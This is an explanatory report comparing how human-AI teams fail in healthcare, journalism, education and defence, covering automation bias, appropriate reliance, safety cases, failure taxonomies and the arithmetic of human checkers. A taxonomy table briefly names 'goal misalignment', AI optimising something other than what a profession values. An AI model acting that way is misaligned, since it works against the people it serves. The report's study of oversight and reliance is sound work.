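# Common Failure Mechanisms in Human-AI Teams: Healthcare, Journalism, Education and Defence

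## How people and AI systems share work in the four sectors

A human-AI team is one or more people and an AI system that jointly produce a decision or a piece of work for which people are responsible. Examples include a radiologist who reads scans in the order that software proposes, a reporter who edits a machine-written draft, a teacher who confirms a suggested mark, and a sailor who watches a gun that can fire by itself, each working with the system involved. Accounts of failure in such teams are often similar across sectors: somebody accepted a wrong output, ignored a right one, or could no longer tell which was which. The causes may differ, however, and a hospital's remedy is worth copying in a newsroom, a school or an army only if it treats the same cause there.

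Researchers disagree about the word "team". A committee of the US National Academies, in *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, adopted a definition in which people and AI systems must collaborate and coordinate to complete a task. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects that the word implies a partner that designers may be unable to deliver, and he prefers terms such as "supertools", which make clear who is in control. The committee kept the word but denied that it makes the machine a person's equal in responsibility or authority. *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, in which the AI should do the kind of work, including coordination, that a human member would do. Software that only reorders a queue of scans would not meet that definition, but it can still contribute to a missed diagnosis, which is a good reason to prefer the wider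 definition when the subject is failure. There is little dispute about responsibility. Lou and colleagues also hold that an AI cannot be fully responsible for a decision, which means that someone else must be.

### Four ways of dividing the work

In some teams the AI advises. Teachers use AI to streamline grading, according to eSchool News' *AI use is on the rise, but is guidance keeping pace?* (2026). If the software proposes a mark for an essay, the teacher can still read the essay and disagree.

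In other cases, AI writes a draft and a person edits it. The Reuters Institute's *AI adoption by UK journalists and their newsrooms* found that one in ten British journalists surveyed used AI at least monthly to write the first draft of an article, and 16% used it for parts of articles such as headlines. This shifts the journalist's job from writing to editing, and mistakes can appear in sentences that the journalist has no particular reason to doubt.

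The standard example of sorting by urgency comes from hospitals, where software searches head scans for signs of bleeding and moves suspected cases to the front of the radiologist's queue. The radiologist still reads every scan, but the software affects how long each patient waits. Its mistakes are most harmful to patients whose bleeding it misses, because their scans are not moved forward.

Finally, the AI may act while a person monitors it. The Phalanx gun, which many navies mount on warships, can detect, track and fire at an incoming missile without a separate command for each shot, while the crew watch and can stop it. Phalanx is decades-old automation, not AI in the current sense, but American policy leaves room for newer weapons to work similarly. The 2012 directive quoted by the National Academies calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional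 Research Service interprets this as requiring people to make broader decisions about how, when, where and why a weapon will operate, but not to control it in real time.

### How widely each sector uses AI

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026. Its headline figure of 81% covers "awareness or use" and includes 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. In 2026, 72% had built at least one use of AI into their work, up from 48% in 2024. Much of that use is reading and paperwork. To summarise research and standards of care, 39% of physicians used AI, and 19% used it to draft replies to patients' messages. Another use was assisting with diagnosis, reported by 17%.

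Journalists show a similar pattern. Of the 1,004 journalists the Reuters Institute surveyed between August and November 2024, 56% used AI professionally at least once a week. The most common use was transcription, which 49% did with AI at least once a month, while 12% used AI that often to check facts or sources. Today's figures are probably higher. Journalists reported less use when asked about AI in general than when shown a list of 31 specific tasks, so surveys that ask in different ways may not be comparable.

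*Student use of AI for homework rises as concerns grow* (eSchool News, 2026) reports survey data from the research organisation RAND showing that the share of American middle school, high school and college students who used AI for homework rose from 48% in May 2025 to 62% in December. Schools were slower to issue guidance. In an earlier RAND survey, only 18% of principals said that their school or district had given any guidance on AI, ranging from 13% in the poorest schools to 25% in the richest.

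Defence has seen the steepest rise. The Pentagon counted 80,000 users of commercial AI tools in December 2025, when it opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives staff access to commercial chatbots. By June 2026 it had 1.5 million, according to its chief technology officer (DefenseScoop, 2026), and by September Fortune (2026) put the total at 1.7 million in a workforce of about 3 million. These users are doing office work, not operating weapons. The number of users is weak evidence of results, and in June Fortune (2026) judged that nobody yet knew whether the work was any good.

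The four sets of figures measure different things, so they cannot be used to rank the sectors. They do suggest that the typical human-AI team, in defence as in the other sectors, consists of a person at a desk checking an AI system's summary or draft. The cases that dominate public debate, such as a weapon that selects a target, are a small part of human-AI work.

### Appropriate reliance

Reliance means acting on an AI output, whereas trust is an attitude towards the system. A nurse may rely on a system she distrusts because hospital rules oblige her to follow it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that measures of trust do not show whether people rely on AI when they should. Judging that requires knowing whether the AI was right.

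| | Person follows the AI | Person overrides the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **AI is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Over-reliance has several possible sources, including automation bias, the habit of giving an automated output more weight than the evidence warrants. The meaning of "following" depends on how the work is divided. With advice it means agreeing, with a draft it means leaving the text unchanged, and with a system that acts by itself it may mean doing nothing. Drafts are the hardest to classify as right or wrong, because a single draft can be right in nine sentences and wrong in the tenth. Overriding a wrong output also doesn't guarantee a right answer, since a doctor can reject a mistaken diagnosis and replace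 it with another mistaken one.

The table has a subtler weakness. Suppose an AI is right in 90 cases out of 100. A person who accepts everything lands in an "appropriate" cell 90 times without exercising any judgement. A colleague who catches five of the ten errors, but wrongly rejects five good outputs, also scores 90. To separate them, Schemmer and colleagues, whose work Raees and Papangelis describe, look only at cases where the person's own first answer differed from the AI's, and where one of the two was right. This gives two ratios:

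- *Relative AI reliance*: of the cases where the person began wrong and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- *Relative self-reliance*: of the cases where the person began right and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person held firm.

Both ratios require a record of what the person thought before seeing the AI's output. Of the 22 studies, 20 collected one. This is seldom possible in workplaces, because the draft or reordered queue usually arrives before anyone has formed a view. Also, 20 of the 22 studies used lay people or crowd workers, so they offer limited guidance on how an experienced radiologist or intelligence analyst behaves.

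### What research on automation had already found

Both kinds of failure in the table had names well before chatbots. In 1997 the human-factors researchers Parasuraman and Riley used *misuse* to mean over-reliance on automation and *disuse* to mean neglect of automation that would have helped. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give an example of each. In a case of misuse, the cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. In a case of disuse, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them.

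Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse of automation to false alarms, and traced those to designers who forget how rare the danger is. For example, a condition might be present in one case per thousand, and an alarm might catch 99% of true cases but also sound in 5% of harmless ones. In 100,000 cases, it would sound correctly 99 times and falsely 4,995 times. With about fifty false alarms for each true one, an operator may learn from experience to ignore it.

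Their remaining term, *abuse*, has no cell in the reliance table, because the table records what one person did with one output, not how others designed that person's job. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator to do whatever the machine does not. It can lead to both misuse and disuse.

*Ironies of Automation*, a short paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) on chemical plants, power stations and aircraft, explains how a job comes to be built that way. Bainbridge observed that designers tend to regard the operator as unreliable and try to remove him, yet leave him the tasks they could not work out how to automate. He must watch the system and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skills that fade without practice, and he needs more skill than normal because something unusual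 has happened. He also needs a current picture of the process. Operators of manual plants used to come in a quarter to half an hour early to build one up. An operator who has only been watching does not have that picture, and in a fast failure he has no time to acquire it.

Monitoring is no easier. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone must notice when the alarm fails. Bainbridge also argued that if a computer is given decisions because it makes them better and faster than the operator, the operator cannot check them as they happen and can judge only whether they look acceptable. She concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task".

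Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" draws on other people's studies, mostly of industrial control, and some parts of its argument apply to the four sectors better than others. A physician who reads AI drafts all day does a different job from an operator watching a dial that rarely moves. A reporter can compare a quotation with the recording, though the check is somewhat dull. The "impossible task" of monitoring automation applies fully where the AI performs better or works faster than the person, and much less where checking the work is easier than producing it. Bainbridge also thought people were impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure.

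### Five conditions of work

Her remedies varied with the setting. She recommended automatic shutdown where stopping the process is cheap and simple, but an aircraft in flight has to be stabilised instead. Failures that unfold within seconds need a reliable automatic response, while a well-practised human can handle slower ones. She also held that people develop working knowledge only by using it and getting feedback on whether it was effective. These points lead fairly directly to three conditions for comparing sectors: how long people have to decide, whether they can undo the harm, and how soon they learn whether their decision was right.

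In journalism and war, however, people must ask whether an opponent is trying to deceive the system, a question that the workings of a chemical plant do not raise. All four sectors also raise the question of who is harmed, because the people using the system may not share the risk as a pilot does with passengers. The entries below are generalisations about typical work.

| | Time to decide | Reversibility of harm | When the truth becomes known | Opponent trying to deceive | Who is harmed |
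|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Healthcare** | Seconds in an emergency, days for a referral | From an easily corrected note to death | Hours for a bleed, years for a missed cancer | Seldom | Patients |
| **Journalism** | Minutes for breaking news, months for an investigation | Corrections rarely reach everyone who saw the error | Often within days, sometimes never | Often: forged images, dishonest sources | People in the story, the public, the outlet |
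| **Education** | Usually days | A school can change a mark, but not easily restore a lost year of learning | Soon for a mark, years for learning | Sometimes: students disguising AI work as their own | Students |
| **Defence** | Seconds in air defence, weeks in planning | None for a death, easy for a staff paper | Sometimes at once; often uncertain after a strike | In combat, constantly | Civilians, enemy forces, one's own side |

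How soon people learn whether an AI system's outputs were right affects how they rely on it. They can learn which outputs to doubt only if they find out which ones were wrong, and a teacher who never hears how a pupil fared later can't learn this. In defence, an opponent can also weaken people's control of the system. A NATO working group cited by the National Academies listed what people need for meaningful control of an AI system: freedom of choice, the ability to affect the system's behaviour, time to do so, an adequate understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict what the system will do. A competent enemy deliberately attacks the last two. Human oversight, in which people watch a system and can correct or stop it, is therefore harder to provide in war than in peacetime, even with the same screen and training.

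Tasks within a row also differ a good deal, and some are more like tasks in another sector. An officer summarising a policy document on GenAI.mil has hours to spare and can redo the summary, and in this respect is more like a physician summarising a chart than a missile crew. An editor with an unverified video and ten minutes to deadline is in some ways closer to an intelligence analyst than to the features desk. Comparisons of failure ought to match tasks, and treat the sector as a rough guide to the conditions under which people do them.

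### Safety assurance and the safety case

Safety assurance is the process of establishing justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its best-known method is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system meets that standard. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) requires the argument to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid" for a given application in a given environment, and to show that the identified risks are tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. A system that is safe in one hospital may therefore need a new argument for use in another.

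The British nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965, and fields including healthcare and high-rise building have since adopted it (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Defence and car manufacturing have also long used safety cases (*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, 2025). More recently, developers of the most capable AI models have written safety cases into their safety policies. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists behavioural tests, comparisons with a human baseline, expert judgement and records from real operation among the types of evidence that a safety case for AI can include.

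For the software that reorders head scans, the top claim might be that it is acceptably safe for setting the reading order in one hospital's emergency department. One supporting claim would be that the software detects most bleeds, which engineers can test on stored scans. Another would be that radiologists still read the unflagged scans with full care. Stored scans provide no evidence for this second claim because it is about how people behave. The UK Ministry of Defence's procedure does allow for such matters. It calls for evidence that staff in key roles were competent and, where a system has limits on its use, an explanation of how users will learn of those limits and how the limits will be enforced.

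Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that merely confirms what its writers had already decided. Feakins and colleagues criticise much current work on AI safety cases for concentrating on tests at the point of release. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because the test planes did not crash. They want the safety case to begin with the design and continue until the system goes out of service. Human-AI teams provide another reason to keep the case open. A radiologist who has worked with the sorting software for a year may well read unflagged scans less closely than she did during the trial, even if the code has not changed.

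## What would make a failure mechanism common to several sectors

A hospital that finds its radiologists reading scans less closely when its AI has not flagged them may turn to aviation or the navy for advice, because both have long experience of people who stop watching a reliable machine. The value of that advice depends on what the cases have in common. Two failures described as "the same" may share only a name, but they can also share a causal process or respond to the same remedy.

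The weakest of these claims is that failures in different sectors share a name. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 reported incidents into 12 types of failure, including "unhealthy dependency". This type covers both a 14-year-old's attachment to a companion chatbot and a Tesla driver who had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds in 37 minutes of his fatal trip. But the boy seems to have wanted company, while the driver had probably stopped expecting trouble, so a device that keeps a driver's eyes on the road would not have helped the boy.

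People can also mistake a name for an explanation. In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) criticised "complacency", a common explanation for accidents with automation, for this reason. They argued that saying a crew missed a fault through complacency replaces one label with another without breaking it down into anything measurable. No evidence can refute such an explanation, and people easily stretch it to situations it was never meant to cover. Other researchers have defended related terms, such as workload and trust, arguing that behaviour, physiological readings and questionnaires can measure them. That defence holds for a study that took the measurements, but not for an accident report that uses the terms without measuring them.

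A failure mechanism is common to several sectors if the same causal process produces the failure in each. A remedy that works in all of them is only some evidence of a shared process, because one remedy can work on failures with different causes. A second reader, for instance, may catch a careless mistake, a forged document or a software fault. The same process may also need different remedies in different sectors, since an editor can hold a story overnight but a missile crew cannot wait.

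### A test in four parts

Philosophers of science call the question of when a causal finding from one population holds in another that may differ from it the problem of extrapolation. Russo (2009), in *Comparative process tracing*, reviews an answer by the philosopher Daniel Steel. One of Steel's main examples is research on whether aflatoxin causes cancer. The rat was the best animal model for humans, but the two species metabolise aflatoxin differently in some important respects. Steel's method is to work out the mechanism in the population that researchers can study, then check the other population at the steps where the two are most likely to differ. Researchers therefore don't need to know the whole mechanism in the second population beforehand, which would make studying the first unnecessary. For human-AI teams, the obvious places to check are the five conditions of work, such as the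 time available and how soon people learn the truth.

Russo adds a warning that several different mechanisms can produce the same statistical pattern. Matching error rates in a hospital and a school would not show that the same thing is happening in both. A failure mechanism is common to two sectors only if the cases in both have:

- the *same trigger*, meaning the condition of work that starts the process, such as an alarm that is usually false;
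- the *same process*, meaning the steps from that condition to the bad outcome, such as an operator learning from experience to ignore the alarm;
- the *same observable signature*, meaning a pattern that this process would produce and rival explanations would not, such as a response rate that falls as false alarms mount up;
- the *same response to a remedy*, meaning that an intervention aimed at one step of the process, such as cutting false alarms, reduces the failure in both.

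The descriptions have to be specific enough to be proved wrong. "The operator relied on the machine too much" fits many accidents, whereas "the response rate falls as false alarms mount up" does not fit a ward where nurses answer every alarm late because they are short-staffed. If nobody has tried the remedy in both sectors, the conclusion that the sectors share a mechanism is provisional, however well the rest matches.

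### Two cases that look alike and two that do not

*Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) groups failures of trust in AI in newsrooms and hospitals under the heading "trust miscalibration". For journalism, however, it cites studies of how much audiences trust news made with AI, and one in which people rated machine-written haiku. For healthcare, it cites work on medical decisions and automation bias.

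The newspaper reader's distrust and the clinician's over-reliance differ on all four parts of the test. A byline triggers the distrust of the reader, who is not a member of the team, while the clinician is responding to advice. She is forming an opinion of a source, whereas he is weighing a recommendation against his own reading of the patient. Her distrust appears as a low credibility rating, and his over-reliance as a right answer changed to a wrong one. Ahmed and colleagues report that audiences regain trust when journalists keep meaningful oversight of the work, but in the hospital a clinician already has the final say and over-relies on the advice anyway.

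*Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious-disease medicine, describes a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of an irregular heart rhythm in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary drugs. Suppose that an editor approves a machine-written draft containing a false quotation, and the newspaper prints it. In both cases, the trigger is a complete and plausible output reaching someone who has not yet examined the source, which is a heart tracing for the clinician and a recording for the editor. The process may also be the same, if both people check only that the output reads sensibly and never examine the source.

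If that account is right, people in both fields should make errors that follow the machine's errors and that they would not have made from the tracing or the recording alone. The account also suggests a remedy, which is to have people examine the source before they see the output. Experiments in healthcare bear on the prediction, but journalism would need an equivalent in which editors work on the same material with and without a machine draft. Without one, the two cases meet the test for a shared trigger and plausibly the test for a shared process, but treating them as one mechanism remains provisional.

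The failures in one pair looked alike but had different mechanisms, and those in the other pair looked different but shared a mechanism. This is a reason to examine closely any scheme that sorts failures by name.

### The taxonomy of Ahmed, Anni and Rony

In a paper from August 2026, Ahmed and colleagues attempt a broad scheme of this kind, synthesising published literature without collecting new data. They divide human-AI collaboration into four stages. In *task allocation*, people misjudge the limits of their own knowledge and so delegate the wrong tasks, or nobody settles who has authority over what. During *interaction*, they have to interpret opaque outputs, and long explanations can tire them into accepting what the AI proposes. At the *feedback* stage, people cannot adjust their reliance if the system does not show how uncertain its outputs are, and too many warnings lead them to ignore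 important ones. During long-term *adoption*, skills fade, it becomes less clear who is responsible, and the strain of keeping up accumulates.

They identify six clusters of risk across these stages and map the clusters to five broad domains by listing supporting works in each cell of a table. The numbers here are counts of those works.

| Cluster | What it covers | Journalism and creative work | Education and science | Healthcare | Defence and public sector | Management and office work |
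|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trust miscalibration** | Relying on AI more or less than its abilities justify | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| **Cognitive burden** | The mental work of checking, interpreting and coordinating outputs | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 13 |
| **Accountability gap** | Uncertainty about who answers for a decision | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| **Capability erosion** | Loss of skill and awareness through long reliance | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
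| **Goal misalignment** | AI that optimises something other than what the profession values | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| **AI anxiety and technostress** | Strain from adapting to AI and from fear of replacement | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

No cell is empty, and Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the six risks are typically present in every field, though their importance varies.

Ahmed and colleagues also claim that the risks cascade. The task, the AI and the person each contribute starting conditions, such as a decision that cannot be reversed, an opaque system or an inexperienced user. These activate one or more clusters, which then activate others. People overloaded with checking take shortcuts and accept outputs they should question. Relying on the AI for a long time weakens their skills, which makes them more dependent and more anxious. If it is unclear who is responsible, they may stop trying to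 control the result. Ahmed and colleagues expect all this to be worse where one person supervises several AI agents, because one agent's error becomes another's input. They also warn that a measure against one risk can increase another. For example, forcing people to think before they accept a recommendation may reduce over-reliance but adds to their workload and frustration.

Technostress is the strain of working with technology that keeps changing, is hard to understand and may make one's skills obsolete. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that it reinforces itself, because exhausted workers cope by handing more tasks to the AI, which deepens their dependence and eventually their anxiety. This is plausible, but one of the works they cite for it is a study of adolescents, not professionals. If the loop exists, workers who report more strain in one month should delegate more in the next, including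 on tasks where the AI is no help, and relieving the strain should reverse the increase. Heavy delegation alone would be poor evidence, since people also delegate because the tool is good.

Ahmed and colleagues describe the whole model as theoretical. They say that the strength and direction of the proposed relationships "remain largely untested", and they call for experiments and long-term studies. They also note that most of the literature comes from well-resourced Western institutions.

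### Do the categories explain anything?

The table has little evidence for comparing the four sectors. In the columns for journalism, education, healthcare and defence, 20 of the 24 cells rest on one or two works, ten of them on just one. Management and office work accounts for 39 of the 83 entries. Some works also have little to do with the cell they are listed in. The only one listed for goal misalignment in education tested whether language models can distinguish belief from knowledge. The only one for capability erosion in healthcare examined people and software diagnosing chest X-rays together, not how radiologists' skills change over the years.

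The clusters are also different kinds of thing. Cognitive burden is a working condition, and so a possible trigger. Trust miscalibration is a pattern of behaviour, and capability erosion is a result that may take years to appear. It makes sense to link them causally, but then the six clusters are not six mechanisms. For example, heavy checking, hasty acceptance and lost skill could be successive steps in one mechanism.

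Trust miscalibration includes both relying on AI too much and relying on it too little, so almost any mistake that a person makes with an output fits the category. A category that fits every failure cannot explain why a particular one happened, which is close to Dekker and Hollnagel's objection to the concept of complacency.

Building categories from actual incidents partly helps. Wang and colleagues described 200 cases, grouped the descriptions and revised the groups over more than sixteen rounds. They split a category when the people in its incidents could have done different things about the failure. Two coders working separately then reached agreement scores of 0.74 to 0.93 for the categories, where 1 is perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues also found 23 more relevant incidents in a sample of records that their search had missed, and all 23 fitted the existing 12 categories. They take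 this as a sign that the list is complete, but it could also mean that the categories are broad, since one of them covers both the boy and the driver.

Researchers can also measure overlap. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026), which concerns AI agents and not human-AI teams, compares lists of failures drawn up separately for six domains. On average, two domains shared 47% of the system-level failure types found in either. Failures of subject reasoning, such as breaking a physical law in science questions or mishandling leverage in a simulated negotiation, were entirely specific to their domain. Human-AI teams may show a similar pattern, with a core of shared failures and many others specific to each profession.

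Broad categories are still useful for finding hazards, which does not require a proven causal theory. A newsroom manager who has read about alert fatigue in hospitals may think to ask how many automatic warnings her fact-checkers dismiss each day. The question is worth asking even if the answer is none, since overlooking a hazard usually does more harm than asking an unnecessary question. On this view, the taxonomy by Ahmed and colleagues is a decent checklist. It becomes misleading only when somebody treats a filled cell as a finding and adopts the hospital's remedy because of it.

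### Starting from a single system

Engineers can also work in the opposite direction, from one particular system. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, borrow the term "left shifting" for moving tests and analysis to an earlier point in a project. Their method has five steps:

1. Draw the activities of the person and the machine side by side, each as a repeating loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting.
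2. Mark every point at which one passes something to the other.
3. Apply general lists of failure types to each of those points.
4. Restate each general failure in terms of the particular application.
5. Trace its causes upstream and its effects downstream.

One of their lists compares what the designer intended with what the user intends, under the familiar headings of use, misuse, abuse and disuse. The other covers the machine's behaviour: how often the output is acceptable, whether the errors have a pattern, whether the same input always gives the same result, how much a small change in the input affects the output, how the system handles uncertainty, and whether it degrades gracefully at the edge of the conditions it was designed for.

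Their worked example is an imaginary AI that recommends a landing order to air traffic controllers when an aircraft makes an unplanned request to land. It was inspired by a real incident in December 2023, when a busy controller missed a chance to bring in an aircraft with a fuel emergency sooner. In one failure, the controller cannot understand the recommendation in time. The cause may be unfamiliar data, or a recommendation that keeps changing in response to small changes in the input. A controller who meets this failure repeatedly may start to ignore the AI, or may follow it without understanding it.

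A single trigger can thus lead to either under-reliance or over-reliance. The taxonomy by Ahmed and colleagues would classify both as trust miscalibration, while the diagram shows where they diverge. It also shows possible points for intervention, such as adding a safety margin around the AI's operating conditions or monitoring for unusual patterns in what controllers accept. Someone comparing two sectors could place their diagrams side by side and look for the step where they diverge, roughly as Steel recommends.

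The method has weaknesses too. Larwood and colleagues offer no fixed procedure for the tracing step, and the air traffic system they analyse is hypothetical. The analysis can produce good hypotheses about how a team will fail, but someone has to observe the team to find out whether it does fail that way. An analyst can also miss whatever the lists do not prompt her to consider, so a broad taxonomy and a detailed diagram may work best together.

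### What evidence each sector has

Applying the four-part test also depends on what people in each sector have recorded. The entries below are generalisations.

| | Main kinds of evidence | What it shows well | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Healthcare** | Trials, and experiments with clinicians | Whether a wrong output changes a decision | Slow effects, and judgements that are a matter of degree |
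| **Journalism** | Audits of AI output, published corrections, surveys | Which errors reached the public | Errors nobody noticed, and what the editor was thinking |
| **Education** | Field experiments, surveys | Changes in marks or test results over weeks or months | Effects on learning over years |
| **Defence** | Accident reports, survey experiments | The sequence of events in a rare disaster, and choices in an invented scenario | Routine work that goes well, and behaviour in combat |

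Failure mechanisms are easiest to detect in healthcare. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, cites a meta-analysis in which wrong advice from decision-support software raised the likelihood of an incorrect clinical judgement by 26%. But the study describes the research in healthcare as limited and concentrated on discrete choices, such as whether to prescribe a drug. A newspaper's published correction is weaker evidence, because it shows that an error got through but not that the editor would have avoided it without the AI.

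Apparent differences between sectors may therefore come from how the studies were done. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four studies that found no automation bias tested experts on tasks from their own field. Several of the other nine paid online workers to judge matters in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. If hospital studies recruit doctors and education studies recruit online workers, doctors will look more careful even if hospitals and schools do not differ.

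Direct comparisons between groups are better evidence. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and found the military group less prone to automation bias. It describes this as the first direct experimental evidence on the bias in a military population. The result cannot show how an experienced missile crew would behave, and the paper recommends similar experiments with non-commissioned officers and mid- to late-career officers.

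Whether teams share a failure mechanism may depend as much on their structure as on their profession. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) classified 54 experiments by how team members depended on one another, divided roles, shared leadership and communicated. In the largest group, of 18 experiments, one AI advised one person, who made the decision. In a much smaller group, the person and the AI did the same job side by side, for instance as team-mates in the video game Rocket League. Hughes and Habli think findings from one of these groups are unlikely to hold in the other, even though both are called "human-AI teams".

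Ten of the 54 experiments were about games, seven about aviation, the military or space, and six about education. Hardly any were about healthcare and none about journalism, partly because Hughes and Habli searched only for papers that used the phrase "human-AI team" in the title or keywords. A fairer comparison, which none of the experiments made, would keep the team's structure the same and vary the profession. Radiologists, editors, teachers and officers would each work on material from their own job, with AIs that make errors at the same rate, and would record their own view before seeing the AI's output.

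## Why a team can do worse than its better member

Such an experiment would also need to measure how well each AI performs when nobody checks it. Otherwise, researchers can learn whether the AI helps the radiologist or the editor, but not whether either of them improves on the AI's own results. Complementarity means that a team performs better than both the human alone and the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) uses the term "human augmentation" for the lower standard of performing better than the human alone. If a doctor diagnoses 75% of cases correctly, the software 90% and the two together 85%, the software has helped the doctor, but it would have diagnosed more cases correctly on its own.

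Vaccaro and colleagues accept that augmentation can be the right measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. Complementarity still matters in those cases, because a person assigned to catch the AI's mistakes may add more mistakes than she removes.

### How checking can lower accuracy

Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *r* the chance that the person ends up correct when the AI is right, and *s* the chance that the person ends up correct when the AI is wrong. Then:

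team accuracy = *a*·*r* + (1 − *a*)·*s*

Suppose *a* = 0.9, *r* = 0.95 and *s* = 0.3. The team's accuracy is 0.855 + 0.03 = 0.885, which is below the AI's 0.9. In 1,000 cases, the person corrects 30 of the AI's 100 wrong answers but replaces 45 of its 900 right answers with wrong ones. For the team to beat the AI, she would have to correct more than 45 wrong answers, so *s* would have to exceed 0.45. Unlike the two reliance ratios described earlier, *r* and *s* can be calculated without a record of what the person thought first.

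A low *s* may come from automation bias or from cases that are hard for everybody. A low *r* comes from rejecting good outputs. Doing worse than the better member is therefore an outcome that different mechanisms can produce, and two teams with the same shortfall may need opposite remedies. Urging a doctor to be more sceptical could raise *s* but lower *r*.

The formula also treats all errors as equally harmful. In the example, the person corrects 30 errors and introduces 45, so she still reduces total harm if the errors she corrects are, on average, more than one and a half times as harmful as those she introduces. That could easily be true if she catches missed tumours but also causes some unnecessary follow-up scans.

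Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which a team did worse than its better member on one task and better on another, with the same interface and equally accurate AIs. When people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, they were right 55% of the time alone, the AI 73% and the team 69%. When they classified pictures of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone, the AI 73% and the team 90%. To raise accuracy from the AI's 73% to 90%, the bird team must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors, and more if it changed any of the AI's right answers to wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, though the experiment did not test this.

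### Two imperfect checkers

Safety engineers have good reason to expect a second checker to help, even one that is worse than the first. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) gives the example of a laboratory researcher who spots 80% of hazards and an AI that spots 70%. If their misses are independent, adding the AI cuts missed hazards from 20% to 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%.

This result assumes that the researcher acts on everything the AI flags and that the two miss hazards independently of each other. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the share of hazards that both miss is 0.06 + 0.5 × √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 15%. Alternatively, the researcher might look less carefully because the AI is there, and so miss twice as many hazards.

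| | Researcher's miss rate on hazards the AI missed | Hazards that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| **No AI** | – | 20% |
| **Independent misses** | 20% | 6% |
| **Researcher's misses double** | 40% | 12% |
| **Correlation of 0.5** | 51% | 15% |

A person's errors and an AI's can be correlated even if the two never interact. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), human and machine judgements may coincide because both rely on the same literature, data or conventional assumptions. A reporter and a chatbot that have both relied on the same mistaken press release will not correct each other. The other source of correlation is influence, where the AI's output changes what the person looks for.

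Radpour recognises that correlated errors are the most dangerous kind, but expects an AI in an advisory role to make errors largely unrelated to lapses of human attention. A small experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives some reason to doubt this. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median miss rate was 29% without the prompts and 61% with them. The experimenters had deliberately filled the test set with AI errors, so the size of the effect is uncertain. If the laboratory researcher also missed 61% of the hazards that the AI overlooked, together they would miss 18% of all hazards, hardly better than having no AI. If the researcher missed more than two-thirds of the hazards that the AI overlooked, adding the AI would make the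 laboratory less safe.

Hospitals can prevent an AI's result from influencing radiologists by hiding it while they read the scan. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the case went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had selected it. Separate readings don't prevent errors that come from shared assumptions, and letting any checker raise the alarm increases false alarms. Two independent checkers that each raise a false alarm in 5% of harmless cases will together raise one in nearly 10% of them.

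### What experiments find on average

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. To combine experiments that scored performance differently, they used Hedges' *g*, which expresses the gap between two average scores in standard deviations. On average, teams outperformed people working alone (*g* = 0.64) but did worse than the better member working alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

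The effect depended on the type of task. When people chose among fixed options, *g* was −0.27. When they created open-ended content, it was +0.19. That gain rests on only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), the university's account of the research, lists classifying deepfakes and diagnosing patients among the decisions, and summarising social media posts among the creative tasks. The result could mean that a newsroom gains more from using AI to draft text than from using it to judge whether a video is fake, although a summary that scores highly for quality may still contain invented quotations.

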